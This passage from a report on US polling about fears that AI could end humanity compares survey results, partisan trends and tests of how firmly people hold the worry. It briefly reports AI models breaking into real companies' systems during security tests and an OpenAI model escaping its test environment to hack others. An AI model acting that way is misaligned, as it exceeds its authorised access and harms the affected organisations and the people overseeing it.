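
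In the detailed tables from 2026, 43% of adults under 30 were concerned, as were 44% of those 65 and over. The figures for men and women were also close, at 45% and 46%.

People with and without a college degree were about equally likely to be concerned, but those with a degree were much more likely to be unconcerned. Among people with a degree, 43% were concerned and 48% were not very or not at all concerned. Among people without one, 46% were concerned, 32% were unconcerned and 22% were unsure. This fits Grace's guess that pessimists had met an unusual number of sceptics because they argued mostly with intellectuals. The support is modest, because graduates in a YouGov panel may have little in common with the people who debated AI on Twitter.

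### Liberals and conservatives

Polls in 2023 gave good evidence that worry about extinction from AI was bipartisan and, if anything, greater on the right. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI could threaten humanity, as did 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

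The change seems to have come late. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, surveyed Americans about 16 concerns over AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall level of concern. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about AI ending humanity. The four-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could easily be chance, since the sample included 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans.

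There had been one earlier hint of a partisan split, in February and March 2026, when YouGov asked 2,177 adults whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Overall, 41% were concerned, close to the figures for AI, but the share was 46% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans. Some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

Part of the contrast between April and September comes from how YouGov grouped people. Many Democrats call themselves moderate, so the gap between liberals and conservatives is usually wider than the gap between the parties. But YouGov's 2023 and September 2026 figures both use ideology, so regrouping can't explain the 19-point rise among liberals.

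Worry that AI will end the human race is still bipartisan in the sense that many people on each side share it, including more than four in ten conservatives. The two sides worried roughly equally until at least the spring of 2026, but they no longer do. Other September polls also show a partisan gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey conducted with The Economist on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. That question covers every kind of risk, and these figures count only the most worried answer, so they don't show a 24-point gap over extinction.

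Conservatives' level of worry about AI stayed the same while liberals' changed. This also differs from the climate-change pattern that *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warned about, in which conservatives became less worried.

One possible reason is that the two groups trust different people. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Donald Trump's dismissal of the warnings may also have made conservatives less worried, though no poll here tested that.

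### The polls of September 2026

Several organisations asked Americans about AI and human survival in September 2026. For Politico, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

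Landymore's title overstates the poll's results. "Moderate" does not suggest terror, and without the people who chose it the total falls to 37%. It is also doubtful that the 17% who chose "almost certain" meant it literally.

Voters were only partly divided in Politico's poll, as in YouGov's. 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters said there was at least a moderate risk, but the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain. This reverses the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which Trump voters were the more worried group, although the questions differ too much to measure the size of the change.

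Politico's pollsters also asked people what they thought of AI leaders' warnings that the technology could kill everyone. About half thought the leaders believed what they were saying, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look powerful. Optimists have often offered the marketing explanation, which gives people an easy way to dismiss the subject. However, someone who thinks an executive is sincere may still think the executive is mistaken.

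CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This question comes closer than most to the pessimists' main fear, systems that no one controls. But "harm people" includes many harms short of extinction, such as a self-driving car running someone over.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported the highest figure of the month, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

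Quinnipiac then asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those polled, 52% chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to hurt others. The answers don't quite support "much more", because people had to pick one. Someone who feared misuse only slightly more counts the same as someone who feared only misuse. For the same reason, the share who fear autonomous AI could be far higher than 33%.

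The result limits what can be concluded from the 73%. Some of those people were probably thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or of an AI-assisted war. Either could in principle cause human extinction, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly described a different danger. Wide agreement in a poll that AI threatens humanity therefore does not show that people accept the pessimists' account of how it would happen.

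### Break-ins and warnings

The September polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. These incidents may have increased the fear measured in the polls, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

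The break-ins can explain only the part of the recovery in worry that came after April 2026. Concern on YouGov's question had already risen from 36% in late 2024 to 45% at the start of that month, about four months before the first of Anthropic's disclosures.

It is hard to say how much of the rise in worry came after April 2026. The Politico and Quinnipiac results are single readings, so they cannot show a rise. The best evidence is the jump among liberals in YouGov's series. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and no one else's answers change, a 19-point rise among liberals adds almost five points to the national figure. But YouGov measured that jump from 2023, and some of it may have happened before the summer, since Democrats were already at 52% in April 2026.

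News events are another possible explanation for any late rise in worry. On 8 September the researcher David Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that superhuman AI could lead to human extinction. Lost Coast Outpost's *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026) quotes him: "Do not underestimate the power of this technology." According to Landymore, he accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Within days Amodei published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. Public First began its interviews for Politico on 13 September.

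Journalists at the time connected the fear to these warnings. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, an NPR report of 15 September, described fears of AI wiping out humanity as having surged over the past week. That places the surge after Coxon's resignation, when most of the break-ins were already public. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes how Molly Kinder, a mother walking home from her children's elementary school, stopped a block away as she scrolled through posts by AI insiders about extinction. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a warning from an industry insider could reach someone who was not looking for it.

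The split by ideology is another reason to think the warnings contributed to the change. Engagious found that warnings from company leaders persuaded liberals but not conservatives, whereas an AI breaking into a company's network should not alarm liberals more than conservatives. This evidence is suggestive at best, because one consultancy's message test cannot show why a national poll figure changed.

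The two causes are also hard to separate. Coxon's claim that future systems could "hack anything" sounds more plausible to someone who has read that current systems hacked real companies by mistake. The Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that combines both causes. To separate them, a pollster would have had to ask the same question in July, late August and mid-September.

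Quinnipiac also found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from its March poll. This suggests that any events in the summer and early September that made people more afraid for humanity did not make them noticeably more pessimistic about AI in their own daily lives.

### Why the figures differ

The table groups the results by what each pollster asked. The number in brackets, where there is one, is the share who chose the strongest answer.

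| Question | Pollster and date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% (19%) |
| | YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% (18%) |
| | MarketingProfs, November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| | YouGov, March 2025 | US adult citizens | 37% |
| | YouGov, June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% (16%) |
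| | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% (18%) |
| | YouGov, September 2026 | Liberals and conservatives | 61% and 44% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 2,177 adults | 41% (14%) |
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence or survival | Monmouth, 2015 | US adults | 44% |
| | Monmouth, January 2023 | 805 adults | 55% |
| | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | 73% (38%) |
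| Believe that AI could threaten humanity | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 adults | 61% |
| | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | About 1,000 voters | 76% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% (17%) |
| Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | CBS News, September 2026 | US adults | Most |
| Robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | 16% |

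Much of the spread comes from how bad an outcome the question describes and how sure of it respondents must be. YouGov asks about AI that *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asks about AI that *could potentially threaten* human survival. It is much easier to be concerned about the possible threat, since anyone who fears the end of humanity should also be concerned about that, but people can be concerned about a possible threat without fearing that AI will end humanity.

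A person might believe that some people would survive any disaster, but that AI might help a terrorist start a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. He could tell YouGov he is not very concerned and tell Quinnipiac he is very concerned without contradicting himself. If many people think this way, 45% and 73% can both be correct, even in the same week.

How pollsters treat undecided people also affects the results. YouGov offers "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it in the spring of 2026. In Quinnipiac's poll, the four levels of concern add up to 98%, so almost everyone chose one. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%, because 45 is 54% of the 83 points that remain. Quinnipiac's rises only from 73% to 74%. This reduces the gap between the two pollsters from 28 points to 20, without accounting for differences in wording or date.

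Timing explains some of the remaining difference. YouGov's last national figure in the table comes from the spring, and Quinnipiac published its poll after weeks of headlines about extinction. The samples differ too, since YouGov draws its respondents from volunteers. It is impossible to say exactly how many points each difference contributes, because any two of these pollsters differ in more than one way.

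The lowest figure in the table, 16%, comes from a YouGov (2025) poll that asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. Robots or AI came fifth. As with the Existential Risk Observatory's request for three events, the 16% excludes people who worry about AI but think three other causes are more likely.

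The party figures show how such a list can mislead. Among Democrats, 56% used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI. Only 12% of Democrats picked AI, against 18% of Republicans, which appears to reverse the partisan difference YouGov found a year later.

Results differ again when polls ask how likely extinction is. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In a mid-2026 poll by The Argument, about a quarter of registered voters called extinction from AI likely.

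Almost all of this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov asked on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). This question measures belief, not worry, so its results are not comparable with the American series. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a rise in concern at about the same time, but about AI's impact in general. Neither is a substitute for a repeated question about extinction, so they don't show whether the American trend holds elsewhere.

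### How many people dismissed the idea

The share of people who are unconcerned or see little risk tests a forecast that people would dismiss the danger more directly than the share who worry does. On YouGov's question, 17% of Americans were not at all concerned in April 2023, 23% in November 2023 and 16% in the spring of 2026. Quinnipiac's figure in September 2026 was 11%, and in Politico's poll 22% saw a very small risk or none. Some of these people may believe the danger is real but refuse to worry about what they cannot change.

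Under a looser definition of dismissal that includes people who were "not very concerned", the total on YouGov's question was 40% in April 2023, 47% that November and 38% in 2026. In November 2023 the unconcerned outnumbered the concerned by four points, so a forecast only that most people would not be worried about AI ending humanity would have been right about that poll. This total stayed below 50% in all of YouGov's national polls from 2023 to the spring of 2026.

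YouGov's 2026 survey asked Americans to choose any words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 11% picked "indifferent", 23% "scared", 47% "concerned" and 54% "cautious". These answers describe feelings about AI in general. Only 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% for deepfakes and 57% for a decline in human oversight of decisions. But when pollsters asked directly about the possibility of extinction, most Americans did not dismiss it in either 2023 or 2026.

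## Tests of how firmly people hold the worry

Asking people whether AI might end the human race may give them a worry they did not have before. If that explains the 46% YouGov found in 2023 and the 73% Quinnipiac found in 2026, the pessimists who expected indifference could still be right that people are indifferent when nobody is asking them.

Some of the worry could come from acquiescence, since respondents in a hurry often agree with any statement that sounds responsible. Some could also come from priming, which happens when a word or an earlier question brings something to mind that affects the next answer.

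In the 1960s, the American political scientist Philip Converse analyzed a survey that put the same questions to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many of them switched sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers would have matched their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones, but the 1956 answers matched both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority had a real opinion and that the rest were in effect answering at random. He called their answers "non-attitudes".

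People who answer at random are hard to detect in an ordinary poll because their answers average out. Suppose 20% of people truly worry about extinction from AI, 28% truly don't, and the other 52% answer at random. About half of the random group will say they are concerned, so every poll will show about 46% concerned (20 + 26). The total can therefore stay steady even if most people have no opinion. Better evidence of real worry would be that people's answers fit their other views, or that they bring up AI themselves.

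### Changing the questionnaire

YouGov tested for priming within days of its first result. In its poll of 3 April 2023, the extinction question came after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and put the one about profound risks after the extinction question. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did, and asked only the others how concerned they were. The level of concern was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

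This is good evidence that the mention of profound risks did not produce the first result. But the second questionnaire began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, which could also put people in a gloomy mood. The two polls may have overstated worry by similar amounts for different reasons.

The second poll also contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to fear that humanity will end, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more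 probable than the vaguer claim it contains. At least 23% of respondents expressed concern about nuclear extinction after expressing none about extinction in general. Concern about AI ending the human race was only three points higher than the general figure, but the share of people who expressed concern only after YouGov named AI could be much larger.

A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. If that many Americans express concern about aliens when a pollster mentions them, some of the concern about AI was probably also prompted by the question. However, only 10% were concerned about all nine threats in the poll. That group includes anyone who would say yes to every threat, so such people can account for at most 10 of the 46 percentage points of concern about AI.

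Rethink Priorities' criticism was that being "concerned about the possibility" of extinction can refer to how likely it is or how bad it would be. Comparing the nine threats also helps address this. All nine lead to the same outcome, so if people had been reporting only how bad extinction would be, concern would have been about the same for each, but it ranged from 25% to 66%. Likelihood does not explain all the differences either. While 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers do not dread it. For AI the two figures were almost equal, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned.

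Answers varied more between groups than random answers would. In the second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users and non-users were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. These patterns suggest that many people's answers reflected a feeling about AI, although it may have been general unease rather than a considered view about extinction.

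### Agreeing and disagreeing with the CAIS statement

Polls that ask people whether they agree with a sentence are more prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree regardless of content. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people both whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and whether they supported it, varying the order of the two questions. It estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

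The close match shows that the majority does not depend on the word "agree". It does not rule out acquiescence, because both versions invite a favourable answer to the same respectable-sounding sentence. A stronger test would give a random half of the sample a sentence making the opposite claim. If most of that half agreed too, the 59% would be weak evidence of what people believe.

Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% agreed with the same sentence, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. A general tendency to agree with survey statements could explain this difference only if students had much less of it than voters.

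To find out why people rejected the statement, Rethink Priorities recruited a new sample, in which 31.2% disagreed. It sorted their written explanations by theme, and an explanation could contain more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
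| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The largest group objected mainly to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", and many mentioned climate change, which is not in the statement. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of young people gave this reason, compared with 27.8% of older people. These people may have thought AI was dangerous but ranked it below other dangers, as Grace expected.

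Far fewer people flatly denied the risk. Of the 31.2% who disagreed, 23.4% wrote that AI would not cause extinction, which is about 7% of the whole sample. By the same calculation, less than 1% dismissed the fear as science fiction, although the staff of 80,000 Hours had worried for ten years about sounding like science fiction. More people may have thought this without writing it, since most comments were short.

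People who answered "not yet" often thought current AI was too weak to worry about. One could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and noted that humanity was still there 39 years later. Objections like the first should weaken as the technology improves. As Bostrom's scenario suggests, the second could become more persuasive with each year that passes without a catastrophe.

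Being able to give a reason is some evidence of a real opinion, though people can also invent reasons when a pollster asks. Comments from people who agreed were less informative, because many just repeated that AI was risky. This could mean that some of them were going along with the statement, but it could equally mean that people find it easier to explain why they disagree than why they agree.

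### What people mean by a percentage

In the same June 2023 survey of 2,407 adults, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the average answer among American adults was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common about 1%.

These three figures describe the same set of answers. They can differ so much because most answers are low and a minority are very high. Imagine eleven people who give these percentages:

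0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 15, 25, 40, 50, 60, 88

The most common answer, or mode, is 1%. The median, or middle answer, is 15%, with five people below it and five above. The mean, usually called the average, is 26% (the total of 286 divided by 11). The four highest answers account for 238 of the 286 points, so the mean mostly reflects the most frightened people. If the last person had answered 99% instead of 88%, the mean would have risen to 27%, while the median and mode would have stayed the same.

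Americans on average see a one-in-four chance of extinction, but the most common answer is 1%, so people can cite accurate figures to support opposite impressions of public worry. The median better reflects a typical person's view. Rethink Priorities separately estimated that 13% of people rule extinction out, a share that can't be worked out from the mean, median or most common answer.

Other surveys have produced the same lopsided pattern. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on human extinction within 50 years. The median estimates were 1% or less, but the means were between 11% and 18%. In a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, 1,321 AI researchers also gave a mean (16.2%) well above the median (5%) for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

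It is less clear that people mean the numbers they give. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked about extinction from AI with answers in words instead of percentages, and estimated that 66% of adults thought extinction "not at all likely". That survey asked about shorter periods, which explains some of the difference, but many people who choose "not at all likely" probably give a percentage above zero when they have to name one.

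The Forecasting Research Institute found that the answer format had a far larger effect, a result readers discussed under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, or 1 in 50. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller.

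Neither answer is obviously the true one. A blank percentage field suggests numbers between 1 and 99, while examples such as lightning strikes suggest tiny ones. One reader thought the examples mattered more than the switch from percentages to odds. Either way, people whose answers can move between 2% and 1 in 30 million probably don't have a number in mind before the pollster asks. They may only feel that extinction is possible but unlikely, and convert that feeling into whatever form the question requires.

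Estimates of extinction risk are also inconsistent across surveys. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five studies in the United States and China, in which people put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% for AI alone. The samples and questions differ, but the gap resembles the one in YouGov's poll, where naming a cause increased concern. People in the five studies also thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the highest priority. By that standard, someone could sincerely put the risk from AI at 15% and still put other problems first.

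### Choosing between threats

Questions that make people choose between threats are harder to answer without thinking. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific threats. Nuclear war was highest at 42%, and a pandemic was second-lowest at 8%.

AI ranked higher when people could rate each threat separately. In YouGov's second poll that month, it ranked fifth of nine threats by level of concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

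The next table compares those ratings with YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the August 2025 poll in which people chose up to three likely causes of extinction.

| Threat | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Among up to three likeliest causes, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI (with robots in 2025) | 46% | 16% |
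| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

The figure for aliens falls almost to zero when people can pick only three threats, while nuclear war keeps most of its earlier figure. AI keeps about a third and drops behind asteroids. The three-choice limit explains some of this fall. The second question was also about likelihood instead of concern, and the polls were more than two years apart. Even so, the comparison suggests that concern about AI was firmer than concern about aliens and softer than concern about nuclear war.

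Adults under 30 were the most likely to choose AI in 2025, with 21% doing so compared with 11% of those 65 and over. So young adults' greater concern in April 2023 was not just a greater willingness to say yes.

### Naming AI without a prompt

An open-ended question is an even harder test, because people have to think of AI themselves. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of extinction. It recruits 300 adults fluent in English through Prolific, an opt-in online panel. Answers such as "robots" or "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

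The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. With 300 people in each survey, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The two later rises are probably real. The last was ten points, and the margin of error on the difference is about seven.

The level is less reliable than the trend. Prolific's volunteers spend more time online than most people, and the Observatory acknowledges that some participants did not take the question seriously or contradicted themselves. Otto had already written in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the December figure was not very meaningful by itself, though he thought awareness was "robustly rising". The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and the summer's news of rogue AI caused the latest increase.

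Between April 2023 and the spring of 2026, the share of Americans who said they were concerned in response to YouGov's closed question fell and then recovered to about its starting level. Over roughly the same period, the share who named AI unprompted doubled. The most likely explanation is that AI came to mind more easily for people who would have expressed concern anyway. If so, the worry became firmer without becoming much more common. This conclusion is tentative because the two series use different samples.

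Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain a similar question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked them by hand. An estimated 9% of adults named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

A year earlier, 17% of Britons had chosen AI when YouGov included it in a list. Most threats should score higher in the open-ended survey, because nearly everyone named three, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. Climate change did score higher, at 58% against 38%. AI scored lower, which suggests that including it in YouGov's list raised its score. According to Rethink Priorities, people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may think of it but fear that writing it down will look silly.

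The second explanation is close to Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, where people hide their alarm because everyone else looks calm. Rethink Priorities partly tested this in its April 2023 survey of Americans by asking respondents to guess what share of the population would consider extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves.

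Some people may therefore have hidden their own belief and revealed it in their guesses about others, or they may just have guessed too high. If the public had behaved like the students in the smoke experiment, each person should have taken other people's calm as genuine and guessed too low. The survey shows no sign of that, at least on the question of likelihood.

### What headlines and arguments change

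If people's worry only reflected what they had last read, a few alarming headlines should change it a lot. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

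The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the headlines almost certainly caused the increase. The effect is small, and a ten-point scale gave weaker evidence of it. A shift this small is hard to reconcile with people either holding a fixed opinion or having no opinion and adopting whatever they read. People gave their ratings straight after reading, so the experiments cannot show how long the effect lasted.

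Hoes and Gilardi also asked separately how likely each kind of harm was and how significant its impact would be. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but rated their impact about the same, even though the end of humanity would be much worse than biased software. Some participants may have scored both near the top of the scale. Others may take "existential" threats to mean serious trouble in general, in which case their answers to polls about extinction are partly about something milder.

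Arguments also seem to have weak effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person gave a probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and answered again. The mean probability was 24% and the median 11%, not far from Rethink Priorities' results. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same probability after reading the argument, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

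One of the arguments was a decoy, introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though anyone who weighed the arguments carefully should have found it irrelevant. It did worse at raising probabilities, coming third from last. In the first, much smaller poll, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them.

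The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the chance of extinction. A reader suggested that this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance at 5%, which gave people who had just answered 11% or more a reason to lower their estimates. The same reader doubted that people meant their first answers, since the world would look very different if the typical person really believed the chance of extinction was 11%.

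In March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares tested the effect of a more intensive attempt at persuasion at Harvard, where Kestin teaches physics. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

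Respondents' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% the first time they answered to 56.9% the second. Most (61%) chose the same range of probabilities both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it, whereas random answers would have moved in both directions about equally. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs. This pattern is consistent with people's opinions being least firm when they know least, though the groups are tiny.

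The audience was self-selected, and even the newcomers arrived with estimates similar to the rest of the audience's and far above the public's, so they are a poor guide to how an uninterested person would react. The study had no control group that answered twice without hearing the talk. Some people may have felt pressure to move towards the speaker's view, and the second survey was taken at the end of the evening, so it did not measure whether they still held that view a month later. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, although the surveys were anonymous.

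A real campaign had a much smaller effect on the wider public. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry over AI in April 2023 and again on 2 and 3 June, just after the CAIS statement made headlines. The share who worried a little or not at all was 72% in April and 68% in June. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. Daily worry was also more closely tied to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting extinction, so warnings about extinction may have little effect on it.

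Campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than existential risk. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

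This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. It cannot show that people dismissed the extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that they struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they did better in the same study, which counts against defensiveness as the main explanation. The unfamiliarity of an AI takeover is a more plausible one.

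In July and August 2026, after news of AI systems breaking into real companies, focus groups responded well to a message that combined the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a case for safety rules that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discusses an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then turns to future catastrophes. The message appealed to both liberal and conservative men and women. No comparison group heard only about the catastrophes, so the tests cannot show how much the order mattered.

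## Whether people grew calmer as AI became familiar

Optimists expected experience, more than persuasion, to calm people. In Grady and Castro's tech-panic theory, fear of a technology fades as people use it and see its benefits, and in January 2025 that seemed to be happening. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (2025) that attitudes were "trending more positive" as use grew. He presented a survey by Ipsos and Google of 21,000 people in 21 countries, in which use of AI had risen ten points to 48%.

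Google sells AI, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Independent pollsters provide a better test because they have asked Americans the same questions repeatedly since ChatGPT's release, though those questions are about AI in general, not extinction.

### Three American series

Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans each May whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In 2023, when they surveyed 5,458 adults, 40% said more harm. They suggested that a "knowledge deficit" might explain why people didn't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. If so, distrust should have shrunk as people learned more.

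People grew calmer about AI between 2023 and 2025. In 2024 fewer people saw AI as harmful than a year earlier, and HR Dive reported that those who knew more about it tended to be less sceptical. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* put the share who thought AI did more harm than good at 31% in May 2025. Since 2023, the share who thought it did equal amounts of harm and good had risen from 50% to 57%, and the share who trusted businesses to use it responsibly had risen from 21% to 31%. An optimist could reasonably have concluded that alarm about AI had peaked in 2023.

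The next survey reversed most of the improvement. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% saw more harm than good, up eight points, while the share who saw more good fell from 12% to 9%. Each survey had more than 3,000 people, so chance can't plausibly explain the eight-point rise. Trust in businesses fell to 27%. A lack of knowledge does not explain the change, since 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

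The Pew Research Center's series looks different. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age. The table shows some of them beside Gallup's, in percentages.

| Year | Gallup: more harm than good | Gallup: under 30 | Pew: more concerned than excited | Pew: under 30 | Pew: 50 to 64 |
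|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | – | – | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 40 | 30 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | Below 40 | 27 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 31 | 36 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
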